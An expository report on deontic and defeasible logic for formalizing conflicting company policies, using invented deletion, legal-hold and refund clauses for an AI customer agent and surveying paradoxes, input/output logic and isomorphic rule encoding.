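# Defeasible logic and formal argumentation for resolving conflicts between norms

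## Conflicting norms and the steps of formalizing them

Defeasible logic and formal argumentation are methods for working out what follows from rules that have exceptions and sometimes contradict each other. They belong to a field that spans logic, computer science and law, and are usually applied to statutes or company policies, which different people wrote at different times but which somebody has to apply together to a single case. Formalizing such a text means restating it in symbols from which a program can compute conclusions. This is useful because each conclusion comes with a record of the rules and facts behind it. Companies have a new reason to want such records now that AI agents answer customers, pay refunds and erase data for them.

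### Norms and deontic operators

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something under stated conditions. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues) surveys how researchers write norms for groups of software agents. It finds no agreement on the full list of parts, but a common core of a status (obligatory, forbidden or permitted), a behaviour, and the agent, role or organization the norm applies to. Many proposals add a context, conditions that switch the norm on and off, and a sanction.

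Many clauses in a real policy are not norms in this sense. *Law and Logic* (Prakken and Sartor, 2015), a review of the field, gives the example of smoking in schools. One rule forbids smoking on school premises, another determines what counts as school premises, and a third empowers the city council to regulate smoking. Similarly, a definition of "customer record" doesn't forbid anything, but people need it to apply a deletion rule.

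Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, uses operators to mark a behaviour as obligatory (O), forbidden (F) or permitted (P). If p stands for "the agent deletes the record", then Op means the agent must delete it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) shows that one operator is enough to define the others. With ¬ for "not", Fp is O¬p (the agent must refrain) and Pp is ¬O¬p (the agent has no duty to refrain).

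That last definition combines two kinds of permission that lawyers distinguish. Prakken and Sartor call a permission weak if it is only the absence of a prohibition, and strong if a norm expressly grants it, usually to defeat an obligation or prohibition. The designer can then choose whether acts that no norm covers are permitted or forbidden. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) built a dialogue agent that takes privacy norms from people in plain English, and their method works with either default. They find it more reasonable to forbid sensitive acts by default, such as sharing personal information, and to permit harmless ones, such as walking or sitting. Forbidding by default looks like the safer choice for an agent with access to customers' money.

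### Five clauses

Suppose that a company has an AI agent handling customer requests, and that these invented clauses bind it:

- **r1** (Group Privacy Policy): delete a customer's record within 30 days of a request.
- **r2** (Group Legal Hold Policy, same rank as r1): do not delete a record under legal hold, that is, one the company must preserve for a legal dispute.
- **r3** (Group Refund Policy): the agent may refund a purchase.
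- **r4** (Fraud Procedure, lower rank than r3): the agent may not refund a purchase on an account flagged for fraud.
- **r5** (Privacy Policy): if deletion is late, notify the customer within 5 days; if that is missed, report to the privacy officer.

Each clause is sensible by itself, but clauses can conflict when a customer asks for deletion while a lawsuit is pending, or wants a refund on a flagged account. Unlike the others, r5 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which requires something only because the company has already failed to meet another obligation.

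### When two norms conflict

Everyone agrees that an obligation to do something conflicts with a prohibition on doing it. Whatever the agent does about a record under r1 and r2, it may end up in breach. Permissions are more contentious. Under one test, which Santos and colleagues trace to work from 1987, two norms conflict only if the agent cannot comply with both. By that test r3 and r4 do not strictly conflict, because an agent that never refunds a flagged account breaches neither. Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of ‘Norm Conflict’ in International Law and Legal Theory*, argues against this narrow definition. If a permission cannot conflict with a prohibition, the usual rules for settling conflicts, such as preferring the later or the more specific law, cannot be used to decide whether the permission prevails. An agent that refuses the customer a refund complies with both clauses, but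 it has in effect decided that r4 prevails over r3, and the customer is entitled to ask why. This report therefore treats a permission to do something as conflicting with a prohibition on doing it.

For two norms to conflict, their conditions must also overlap. The legal philosopher Alf Ross distinguished cases where the conditions coincide, where one norm's conditions lie wholly inside the other's, and where they overlap only in part. Every refund on a flagged account is a refund, so the conditions of r4 lie inside those of r3. The conditions of r1 and r2 overlap only in part, because most people who request deletion are not in litigation, and most records under hold belong to people who never asked for deletion.

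Some apparent conflicts are not real. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, consider someone who says "you must cook on Monday" and also that helping to cook in the morning is optional. They argue that there is no conflict to resolve, since a duty to do something general is not a duty to do it in each particular way. By the same reasoning, r5 could coexist with a clause that makes e-mail optional, because a phone call would also notify the customer. Other conflicts can be detected only with knowledge of the business. "Close the account on request" seems compatible with r2 unless one knows that closing an account erases the record.

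Legal theorists have argued over whether a conflict like that between r1 and r2 exists in the texts or only in the case. *Uninormative conflicts in the general theory of normative conflicts*, by Azevedo, discusses two traffic norms with the same structure: drivers must stop at a stop sign, and drivers must not stop near a government institution. The two rules conflict only where a stop sign stands near a government institution, so some authors conclude that the facts create the conflict. Azevedo disagrees, using an argument from the legal theorist Giovanni Battista Ratti. Whatever holds of all citizens holds of unemployed citizens, so a rule that citizens pay tax already contains a rule that unemployed citizens pay tax. This contradicts an exemption for the unemployed even if no citizen is unemployed. On this view, a reader can find the conflict in the rules alone, and the facts determine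 only whether it ever occurs in practice.

This seems right but incomplete. It means that a company can search its policies for possible conflicts in advance, but because r1 has a deadline, the agent can sometimes avoid the conflict. If the hold ends on day 20, the agent can delete the record on day 25 and comply with both clauses. The conflict is unavoidable only when the hold lasts past day 30, and no one can tell from the policy how long a lawsuit will last. *In Concreto Antinomies, Predictability, and Lawmaking* (2020) includes a category for conflicts of this kind, which it calls "practically unpredictable". Belchior and da Silva (2017), in *Detection of Runtime Normative Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems based on Execution Scenarios*, address conflicts between software agents' norms that appear only at runtime. They say earlier work had not investigated these conflicts in the design phase.

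Advance checks can also miss conflicts that arise only among three or more norms, because every detection method that Santos and colleagues describe compares norms two at a time. Suppose one clause requires an agent to answer each complaint by phone or e-mail, a second forbids phoning about fraud, and a third forbids e-mailing about fraud. An agent facing a fraud complaint can satisfy any two of these clauses but not all three.

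### Why ordinary logic suits exceptions badly

In classical logic, a conclusion φ that follows from a set of premises Σ also follows from Σ together with any further premises Σ′. Logicians call this property monotony. Mathematics depends on it, since a theorem should still hold after other theorems are discovered.

Policies do not work this way. Rule r1 and a customer's request together imply that the agent must delete the record. If the agent then learns of a legal hold, r2 implies that it must not delete the record. Under monotony the first conclusion still stands, so both Op and O¬p hold. Standard deontic logic includes the principle that obligations cannot conflict, ¬(Op ∧ O¬p), so the premises are now inconsistent. Classical logic derives every statement from inconsistent premises, including that the agent must refund every sale the company has ever made.

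One could rewrite r1 as "delete on request, if there is no legal hold". This works for a single exception. By the tenth, the formal r1 no longer resembles the sentence the privacy team wrote, and each new exception anywhere in the company requires editing r1 again. The agent would also have to prove that none of the ten exceptions applies before deleting anything.

Defeasible reasoning keeps the right to withdraw a conclusion when more information arrives, and logics that allow this are non-monotonic. The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) also uses, is a bird called Tweety. Birds usually fly, so Tweety presumably flies; then Tweety turns out to be a penguin. "Penguins are birds" is a strict rule, whose conclusion always follows when its conditions hold. "Birds fly" is a defeasible rule, whose conclusion follows unless a contrary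 rule applies and is not overcome. A priority is a statement that one rule prevails over another when they conflict. Writing ⇒ for a defeasible rule and > for a priority, and leaving out the deadline, the deletion case becomes:

r1: request ⇒ O delete
r2: hold ⇒ F delete
r2 > r1

A request alone obliges the agent to delete. If a hold is added, the agent must not delete, so the earlier conclusion no longer follows even though r1 is unchanged.

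The third line, however, is invented, since nothing in the company's clauses supplies it. Lawyers have three traditional grounds for a priority: the higher-ranking norm prevails, or the later, or the more specific. None of these decides between r1 and r2, because they have the same rank, neither is a special case of the other, and the clauses are undated. For refunds, two grounds conflict, since rank favours r3 and specificity favours r4. Prakken and Sartor recall that researchers on AI and law encountered this problem early, because priorities are often disputed in legal practice, and that it led them to develop logics in which a program can also reason about priorities.

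Even specificity depends on how the encoder writes the rule. In the 2026 calculus of Olson and colleagues, which ignores rank, a narrower prohibition makes an exception to a broader permission regardless of which came first, but between norms about the same behaviour the later one prevails. If the encoder treats "refunding a purchase on a flagged account" as the behaviour that r4 forbids, r4 is narrower and prevails. If the encoder instead treats the behaviour as "refunding a purchase" and the flag as part of the context, both norms are about the same behaviour and the later one prevails.

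### From the British Nationality Act to language models

The idea of putting law into logical form predates the computers that could use it. In the 1950s the legal theorist Layman Allen proposed rewriting legal texts to make their logical structure explicit. In his method, the analyst separates the component statements, labels them, lists the possible readings and restates the chosen one. For example, a post open to "persons having a degree in economics and in law" could require both degrees or either one. According to Prakken and Sartor, drafters of official texts mostly did not adopt the method because the results were often long and inelegant.

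*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) shaped the field. In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 pages of the 73-page act into rules for the programming language Prolog, without expert legal help. The translation came to about 500 rules, and about 150 of them ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. A user could ask, for example, whether Peter was a British citizen on a given date. The program prompted the user for missing facts, and for vague terms it could give a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

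The program encoded exceptions using negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails. This takes little compute and often matches how statutes work, but it assumes that the program contains every relevant fact. An agent that applied it to r2 while the register of legal holds was offline would find no hold and delete the record.

The act contained a good example of defeasible reasoning. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless the contrary is shown. If the parents are later found and neither qualifies, the conclusion that the child is a citizen must be withdrawn. The act made no provision for this, and its drafters seem not to have foreseen it.

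Sergot and colleagues had already considered company rules, suggesting that an airline could encode its ticket refund policy so that customers could get explanations of its decisions. Rule-based systems spread in public administration, and Prakken and Sartor report that they greatly reduced errors in processing benefit claims. Meanwhile, researchers turned to exceptions, priorities and modelling legal argument. More recently, they have turned to having language models draft the encoding, a task that took Sadri a summer.

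### The order of the work

A team that formalizes a set of policies has roughly these jobs to do:

1. Collect the texts, and record the version and rank of each.
2. Divide them into clauses, give each an identifier, and separate norms from definitions.
3. Choose the atoms, the basic true-or-false statements such as "the record is under hold".
4. Write each clause as one or more rules, with its deontic operator, and mark each rule strict or defeasible.
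5. Look for possible conflicts, and set priorities with the ground for each.
6. Decide what the program should conclude when no priority settles a conflict.
7. Encode what follows from a breach, as in r5.
8. Test the encoding on cases whose answers people already know.
9. Store the rules in a form that other systems can read, and update them when the texts change.
10. Assign each norm to the agents that it binds, and have them record the reasons for each decision.

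Everyone who formalizes norms has to return to earlier steps. When Sergot and colleagues formalized the British Nationality Act, they began with a simple relation, "x is a parent of y". A later section let children become legitimate through their parents' marriage, so they had to replace the relation throughout with one that included when a person became a parent in the act's sense. Once there were hundreds of rules, it was "largely a matter of luck" whether a change was easy. They saw no alternative to trial and error when formalizing existing legislation.

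### What an auditor would ask

Suppose a customer requests deletion on 1 March, and on 31 March the agent still has the record because of a legal hold. An auditor would want to know which clauses applied, which prevailed, why, and on what facts. Clauses r1 and r2 applied, and r2 prevailed. The facts are the date of the request, the entry in the hold register, and the time the agent read it. The reason is harder to give, because citing the priority r2 > r1 leaves open who set that priority and on what authority.

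The 1986 program could already explain part of this, because a user who typed "how" got the rule and the facts behind a conclusion. It had less to explain about which rule prevailed, since the drafters of the act had often settled that with phrases like "subject to subsection (2)". Policies written by a privacy team and a legal team that never read each other's work don't contain such phrases.

Classifying the facts can also be difficult. Prakken and Sartor hold that exceptions and hierarchies in statutes usually give clear outcomes, and that disagreement comes more often from how people interpret the words. For example, if the agent had removed only the customer's name from the record on 20 March, people could disagree about whether it had deleted the record. A program with an atom for "deleted" will reason correctly from either answer, but a person has to decide which answer to enter.

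## Representing obligations without contradiction

Georg Henrik von Wright established deontic logic as an academic field in 1951, and most later work starts from a close relative of his system, standard deontic logic. It adds the operator O to ordinary propositional logic, with three principles that Paul McNamara's essay *Deontic Logic* lists:

- **K**: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
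- **D**: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation**: if logic alone proves p, then Op.

Necessitation looks odd because it makes "the agent deletes the record or does not" obligatory, but logicians mostly keep it for technical convenience. Together with K, it yields the rule RM: if p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq. RM causes many of the problems discussed below.

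These formulas are usually read in terms of ideal worlds, the possible situations in which everyone complies with every norm in force. Op is true if p holds in all the ideal worlds, and Pp is true if p holds in at least one. D is then the assumption that there is always at least one ideal world.

### Why r1 and r2 collapse

Let p stand for "the agent deletes the record", and write the two clauses with the ordinary "if … then" of logic:

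1. request → Op (r1)
2. hold → O¬p (r2)
3. request ∧ hold (the facts)
4. Op (from 1 and 3)
5. O¬p (from 2 and 3)
6. ¬O¬p (from 4 and D)

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other because in an ideal world the agent would have to both delete the record and keep it, which is impossible.

Dropping D removes this contradiction but doesn't help much, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains, because everything then becomes obligatory. Take any statement q at all:

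7. p → (¬p → q) (a truth of logic)
8. O(¬p → q) (from 4 and 7, by RM)
9. O¬p → Oq (from 8, by K)
10. Oq (from 5 and 9)

Here q could be "the agent refunds every purchase" or "the agent refunds no purchase", so the agent must do both. Without D, the set of ideal worlds can be empty, and every statement is true of all members of an empty set.

If one keeps D and leaves out the facts, lines 1 and 2 imply that a request and a hold never occur together. A company that encoded its policies this way could prove, without checking the hold register, that no customer in litigation has ever asked for deletion.

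### Ross's paradox

Even a single obligation can cause trouble. In 1941 Alf Ross, the legal philosopher who classified overlaps between norms, pointed out that "you ought to post the letter" implies "you ought to post the letter or burn it". This follows by RM, because posting the letter logically implies posting or burning it. The conclusion seems wrong because burning the letter looks like a way to comply with the derived obligation.

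Standard deontic logic doesn't permit burning the letter, which still breaches the original duty to mail it. The mistake is to treat every consequence of an obligation as a separate instruction. An agent working from a list of derived duties could sell a record and log the duty to "delete the record or sell it" as fulfilled. An encoder can prevent this by checking compliance only against the norms written in the policy. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes Ross's inference among 11 basic patterns for testing whether language models follow the logic or human judgment.

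### Chisholm's paradox

Roderick Chisholm's puzzle of 1963 concerned a man who ought to help his neighbours. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) has an office version, which with the breach added runs:

1. The manager ought to review the budget.
2. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval.
3. If she does not review it, she ought not to submit it.
4. She does not review it.

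These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. With b for "she reviews the budget" and s for "she submits it", the literal encoding in McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* would be Ob, O(b → s), ¬b → O¬s and ¬b. The first two give Os by K, and the last two give O¬s by ordinary logic. Os and O¬s are inconsistent under D.

Sentences 2 and 3 are worded alike, but encoding them alike makes one of them redundant. If sentence 2 becomes b → Os, it follows from ¬b alone, because ordinary logic counts a conditional as true whenever its condition is false. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬b → ¬s), it follows from Ob, but so does O(¬b → s), which has the opposite effect. Similarly, if r5 were encoded as O(late → notify), r1 would already imply it once a customer had requested deletion, and would also imply O(late → conceal the delay). The company could then repeal r5 without changing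 any of the program's conclusions.

McNamara and Prakken trace the contradiction to two ways of deriving an obligation. Deontic detachment derives the duty to submit from the duty to review. Factual detachment derives a duty from what the manager has actually done. The encoding mistake is to derive a later duty by assuming that someone has met the earlier one. For example, a workflow might submit the budget on the day the review is due without checking that anyone reviewed it.

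Even without D, the literal encoding has another defect, which Prakken and Marek Sergot called the pragmatic oddity. Because two separate obligations combine into one, r1 and r5 together would oblige the agent both to delete the record on time and to notify the customer that the deletion is late.

### Forrester's gentle murder

James Forrester's paradox of 1984 needs only one act. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets it out in eight steps, which come down to these:

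1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith murders Jones.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently (from 2 and 3).
5. Murdering Jones gently implies murdering him.
6. So Smith ought to murder Jones (from 4 and 5, by RM).

This contradicts line 1. Company policies contain many pairs of this kind, such as "do not send customer data outside the company" and "if you do send it, encrypt it". Suppose the encoder uses a single atom for "sends encrypted data" and records that sending encrypted data is sending data. An agent that breaches the ban then acquires a duty to send data. The mistake is to put both the act and its manner under O. McNamara and Prakken describe one repair, which puts only the manner under O, so that the duty is for the data to be encrypted.

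Solutions to Chisholm's paradox that separate the duties in time fail here, because the killing and the gentleness happen together. Joaquin argues that O should apply to imperatives rather than descriptions of acts, which would make the paradox ill-formed, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on a solution. Rejecting RM would block both Ross's and Forrester's derivations, but a duty to delete a whole record would then no longer imply a duty to delete the address in it, which seems a serious drawback.

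### Dyadic obligation

A more popular repair, dyadic deontic logic, expresses conditional obligations with a two-place operator, O(a/b), meaning that a ought to be the case given b. Uzquiano's chapter *Deontic Logic* explains why this operator cannot be defined from plain O. If O(a/b) meant b → Oa, anyone who did not oversleep today would have a conditional duty to hand over a million dollars given that they overslept. If it meant O(b → a), a duty not to disturb the neighbours would imply a duty to argue with them given that one disturbs them.

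The semantics of Bengt Hansson and David Lewis ranks worlds from better to worse, and O(a/b) is true if a holds in all the best worlds where b holds. This makes Chisholm's sentences consistent, because the manager reviews and submits the budget in the best worlds but does not submit it in the best of the worlds where she does not review it. Similarly, in the best worlds where Smith murders Jones, he does it gently.

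The drawback is that factual detachment fails. From O(¬s/¬b) and the fact that the manager has not reviewed the budget, one cannot derive that she ought not to submit it now. McNamara and Prakken note that accepting both kinds of detachment brings the contradiction back. A logic without factual detachment is of little use to an agent that must use r1 and a request to derive a duty to delete a particular record.

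Exceptions are also hard to represent. O(a/b) does not imply O(a/b ∧ c). This is the right result when c is a legal hold, but it also means that a duty to delete on request doesn't automatically cover requests with an irrelevant extra detail, such as arriving on a Tuesday. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, addresses this problem and another raised by the philosopher John Horty. Horty's problem arises when r2 is written as an exception to r1, so that r1 requires deletion given a request and r2 forbids it given a request and a hold. On the Hansson-Lewis semantics, these rules imply that there ought not to be a hold given a request, which would give the company an unintended duty to avoid being sued by people who request deletion.

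Parent's solution ranks worlds both by how ideal they are and by how normal they are. It evaluates an obligation only among the most normal worlds that meet the obligation's condition, and a world is no worse because the agent departs from r1 under an exception. Obligations also apply in more specific circumstances unless a more specific obligation overrides them, so the Tuesday request is covered.

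### Input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre took a different approach in 2000. Many philosophers hold that a norm, unlike a statement, is neither true nor false. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) criticizes most deontic logics for ignoring this and joining norms with "and", "or" and "not" as if they were statements. *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual compromise, in which "Leave the room" has no truth value but "according to the house rules, John ought to leave the room" does. Logicians call the second kind of sentence a normative proposition.

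In input/output logic a norm is a pair (body, head), which *Subordination Algebras as Semantic Environment of Input/Output Logic* (2022) reads as "given the body, the head is obligatory". So r1 is (request, delete) and r2 is (hold, ¬delete). In the simplest version, the program takes the facts and their consequences, finds the norms whose bodies are among them, and outputs the heads of those norms and the heads' consequences as obligations. The procedure does not turn facts into obligations or obligations into facts.

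This alone doesn't settle conflicts. Given a request and a hold, the output contains both "delete" and "¬delete", and therefore every statement. Constrained input/output logic, from 2001, also requires the output to be consistent with itself and with any constraints one sets. The program looks for the largest sets of norms that meet this requirement. One such set leaves out r2 and another leaves out r1, so a cautious program that keeps only what both sets support concludes nothing about deletion. Deciding whether to delete still requires a priority between r1 and r2, but the conflict no longer affects refunds.

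Chisholm's paradox can be handled by using the facts as a constraint, so that the output must be consistent with them. The manager has not reviewed the budget, so the program sets aside the duty to review it and outputs the duty not to submit it. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) notes that a violated obligation is then missing from the output even though it is still in force. An auditor who read only the output would not see that the manager had done anything wrong.

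### Violated or overridden

Suppose again that a customer asked for deletion on 1 March and that the record still exists on 1 April. If a legal hold was in place throughout, r2 overrides r1 because r2 > r1, so the agent had no duty to delete the record and no breach has occurred. If there was no hold, r1 was in force and the agent violated it by failing to delete the record, so r5 now requires the agent to notify the customer.

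Van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, argue that a defeasible deontic logic must distinguish these cases. Another obligation can cancel r1, so that it no longer applies, whereas a violation only overshadows r1, which still applies. A program that treats both cases the same way will either miss real breaches or report lawful retention as a breach. A hold that begins on 5 April also does not undo a breach in March.

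A clause about a breach is easy to mistake for an exception. Suppose a clause required the agent to freeze any record it had failed to delete by day 30, so that the privacy officer could inspect it. The condition "request, and not deleted in time" is more specific than "request", and freezing conflicts with deleting. A program that always applies the more specific rule would therefore treat the freeze clause as overriding the deletion rule r1 and find no violation.

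Parent uses a test from Tan and van der Torre to exclude this. One obligation can override another only if the overridden obligation can still be fulfilled when the condition of the overriding one holds. A legal hold passes this test, since an agent can still delete a record under hold. The freeze clause fails it, since its condition is that the agent did not delete in time. The clause is therefore a contrary-to-duty obligation, and r1 remains violated. Parent's full definition also requires the overriding obligation to be more specific, which r2 is not, but an encoder can apply this test alone, whatever the priority is based on.

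### Whether the conflict needs a new logic

Ratti (2013), in *Normative Inconsistency and Logical Theories*, argues that conflicts between norms do not call for a defeasible logic, because standard systems can account for them if one separates norms from propositions about norms. "The Privacy Policy obliges the agent to delete" and "the Legal Hold Policy forbids it" can both be true, just as a historian can describe a contradictory treaty without self-contradiction. McNamara and Prakken attribute a similar view to Carlos Alchourrón. Ratti also criticizes defeasible logic itself. If it describes how people reason, it is unclear at which stage they are supposed to resolve the conflict. If it tells them how to resolve it, Ratti thinks it either reduces to ordinary deduction or fails.

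Ratti has a point that the solution doesn't come from the logic. Someone had to set the priority r2 > r1, and a programmer could then write the exception into r1 and use ordinary deduction. But this kind of rewriting made r1 unrecognizable by the tenth exception. The case for defeasible logic is therefore mostly practical, since it keeps the clauses as their owners wrote them and records the priority separately, where someone can inspect it. An agent with a consistent description of a conflict still has no instruction to follow.

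In the blog post *ICAIL 2021*, a practitioner who encodes legislation calls defeasibility "absolutely critical" but sees no demonstrated benefit in deontic operators. The practitioner had looked at Turnip, a programming language based on defeasible deontic logic, and wondered whether labelling something a "perdurant achievement obligation" was any more convenient than writing out what happens on breach. McNamara and Prakken had earlier found few applications of deontic logic to representing law, perhaps because so many legal concepts are definitions. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) offers a compromise for answer set programming, a form of logic programming. It avoids Chisholm's contradiction by treating obligations as constraints that other rules may pre-empt, and never as premises for further conclusions.

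The practitioners are probably right about rules for refund eligibility. Deletion rules are harder to encode because they have to distinguish "the agent has deleted the record" from "the agent must delete it". A company needs this distinction more than it needs modal logic. A plain atom such as "deletion due" could express it, but the encoder would then have to write separate rules for when two duties clash and when one has been breached.

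### Letting a language model use different logics

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, January 2026) directly compared first-order logic, standard deontic logic and two dyadic logics on 103 cases, 47 of them from bioethics. Language models translated short arguments into formulas, which a theorem prover then checked. If the proof failed, the model revised its explanation, up to three times.

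Standard deontic logic did best overall. With it, GPT-4o reached a valid explanation in 77.67% of cases and needed fewer revisions than with the other logics. First-order logic did best on commonsense reasoning but poorly overall, while the dyadic logics were more prone to syntax errors. Standard deontic logic did surprisingly well for a system with so many known paradoxes, but none of the five categories of cases was devoted to breached duties. Farjami and colleagues tested no default or argumentation logics, and they used only GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, both long since overtaken.

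One of their cases resembles the conflict between r1 and r2. A patient confused by fever refuses life-saving treatment, so respect for autonomy seems to count against treating, while the patient's wellbeing counts in favour. Only a dyadic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones led to a proof, and only after the model added a sentence saying that the duty to treat "takes precedence" when a refusal is not autonomous. That priority is reasonable for a feverish patient. But a model that explained a deletion decision in this way could supply r2 > r1 itself, and the prover would confirm that the conclusion followed without checking whether anyone at the company had approved the priority.

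## Turning policy clauses into traceable rules

Before anyone at the company can approve a priority between two rules, someone has to write the rules so that the policy owners can check them against the policy text. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for this and tries it on Italian law. Its wording guidelines are short enough to apply to the refund clauses, r3 and r4.

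### Encoding r3 and r4

The encoder first splits the text so that each piece contains one norm. Clauses r3 and r4 already contain one norm each, but the encoder would need to split r5 at the semicolon.

The next step is to define the atoms. Under the guidelines, a noun and its adjective form one atom ("divorced spouse" becomes divorced_spouse), and so does a verb with its subject and objects. The refund clauses then need three atoms: purchase, flagged_account and refund. Each should have a line of plain English stating when it is true. Writing this line for flagged_account exposes a gap, because clause r4 doesn't specify whether the account must be flagged when the customer buys or when the customer asks for the money back. The encoder has to ask the fraud team and write down the answer.

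Definitions are treated separately from duties. The guidelines turn sentences built on "is" or "becomes" into strict rules, so "a sale is a contract" translates to sale → contract. If the Fraud Procedure had a glossary saying that an account is flagged once the fraud team opens a case on it, that definition would give a strict rule with no deontic operator.

The operator for "may" in r3 is P. "May not" in r4 most naturally means F, but it could mean only that the Fraud Procedure itself grants no permission, and then r4 wouldn't conflict with r3 at all. The encoder chooses the prohibition and records the choice. With the source address of each rule in brackets, the result is:

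r3: purchase ⇒ P refund [Group Refund Policy, r3]
r4: purchase, flagged_account ⇒ F refund [Fraud Procedure, r4]
definition: case_open → flagged_account [Fraud Procedure, glossary]

In a real company, the address would include the document version and clause number. With these addresses, an auditor can trace a rule to the sentence it encodes, and the fraud team can list the clauses that no rule cites and ask whether the encoder left them out on purpose. The priority between r3 and r4 stays blank for now because the encoder has no authority to choose it.

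Encoders working on the same rules will pick different names for the same thing. To limit this, Cristani and colleagues recommend an agreed glossary of atoms, including synonyms and antonyms.

### Isomorphism

Around 1990, AI and law researchers began to call an encoding isomorphic if its structure matched that of its sources. Jørgen Karpf gave five conditions for this in 1989. The encoding must represent each legal source separately, preserve each source's structure, preserve the references between sources, and keep all this separate from the handling of queries and facts. If the law includes procedures, the system must also follow them in order.

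Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, dropped the condition about procedures and reduced the rest to a practical test. Each item in the encoding must come from a self-contained piece of text that one can name. This test allows one clause to produce several rules but forbids merging several clauses into one rule. Prakken and Schrickx (1991), in *Isomorphic models for rules and exceptions in legislation*, were stricter and counted splitting one clause into several rules as a violation.

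The looser test is enough for the two main benefits. The first is that someone who knows the policy but can't program can compare a single rule with its clause and judge whether they match. This works only if the rule means the same thing out of context, so the order in which the program reads its rules must not affect the outcome.

The other benefit is that the rules are easier to update. If each rule comes from one clause, developers can go straight from a changed clause to the rules that need editing. Bench-Capon and Coenen were building a system for compensation claims against British Coal, and their estimates for court judgments, regulations, instructions, policy decisions and other changes add up to as many as 100 a year. They reported that three developers, two of them new to legal systems, built a pilot in six person-months, but acknowledged that a single case proves little.

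Marek Sergot, who had led the work on the British Nationality Act, objected that years of amendments often leave legislation a mess, and that a faithful encoding copies the mess. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that legislators will keep amending the messy text, and that the experts who check the encoding know the text in that form. A tidier version would need reinterpreting after every amendment. Their argument seems right for company policies too, although a company can rewrite a bad policy far more easily than a programmer can rewrite a statute.

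They also noticed that staff often don't work from the legislation. British social security officers, for example, mostly thought in terms of their department's manuals. In that case they advise matching the encoding to the manual, although this means waiting for a new edition whenever the law changes.

### Where to put an exception

Suppose the company decides that r4 should prevail over r3. The encoder can fold the exception into the general rule:

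r3: purchase, ¬flagged_account ⇒ P refund

The encoder can instead leave both rules unchanged and add the priority r4 > r3. The two versions permit the same refunds as long as the agent knows whether the account is flagged. If it doesn't know, the folded r3 does not apply.

Now suppose the retail team issues a second exception, that gift cards are not refundable. In the folded version the encoder has to reopen r3:

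r3: purchase, ¬flagged_account, ¬gift_card ⇒ P refund

The sentence in the Group Refund Policy hasn't changed, but its encoding now contains material from three documents. With separate rules, the encoder adds a rule forbidding refunds on gift cards and gives it priority over r3, leaving r3 and r4 unchanged. The difference grows when an exception affects more rules. Prakken and Schrickx cite a section of the Dutch rent act that exempts short-term lets from the whole act. Writing that exemption into the rules it affects would mean adding a condition to every other section.

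Folding also hides the decision that the lower-ranking Fraud Procedure overrides the Refund Policy, since the only trace of it in the folded version is a ¬ sign. A priority can have its own source reference, such as the minutes of the meeting that approved it.

But an encoder who writes a separate rule for each clause still needs to know the other clauses. Prakken and Schrickx distinguish isomorphism, which concerns the finished encoding, from modularity, which concerns the process of writing it. Their example is Dutch criminal law, which set a maximum of fifteen years for intentional killing and twelve for killing in a duel to the death. A program that prefers the more specific rule won't treat the duel rule as more specific, because the duel rule's text doesn't mention intention. The encoder has to add that duelling to the death implies an intention to kill, and would think of this only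 after noticing the conflict. The encoder likewise has to read r3 before writing r4 > r3.

A third option, exclusion, has an exception switch the general rule off instead of contradicting it. Clause r4 would then become "if the account is flagged, r3 does not apply". In *Isomorphism and Argumentation*, Bench-Capon and Gordon compared such styles on a fragment of German family law, under which close relatives must support each other, with exceptions. In their example, Gertrude is needy and her relative Max can't afford to support her. With contradictory rules, the program displays an argument that Max must pay and an argument that he need not. With exclusion, it shows that the general rule doesn't apply to him, which leaves no argument to rebut. The legal experts they had worked with preferred exclusion. Bench-Capon and Gordon counted both styles, and a mixture of the two, as isomorphic, so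 an encoder can't choose between them on isomorphism alone.

If r4 only switches r3 off, no rule permits or forbids a refund on a flagged account, so an agent that permits whatever no norm covers would refund the purchase. The version of r4 that contradicts r3 is safer here and closer to the wording "may not".

### Where the correspondence breaks down

Encoders can be tempted to merge clauses that refer to each other. Bench-Capon and Gordon imagine an act that defines "pensionable age" in one section and uses it in many others. If an encoder copies the definition into each rule, they must find and update every copy when the age changes. They can avoid this by writing the definition once and referring to it by name, so that only one rule needs editing.

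The same approach works when a term's meaning is spread over several documents. If a court or a commentary clarifies a term, Bench-Capon and Gordon would add the clarification as a separate item with its own source. The company could do the same for the word "flagged" if the glossary gives one part of its meaning and a memo from the fraud team gives another. An auditor would then need to follow several addresses to understand one atom, but could still find every source.

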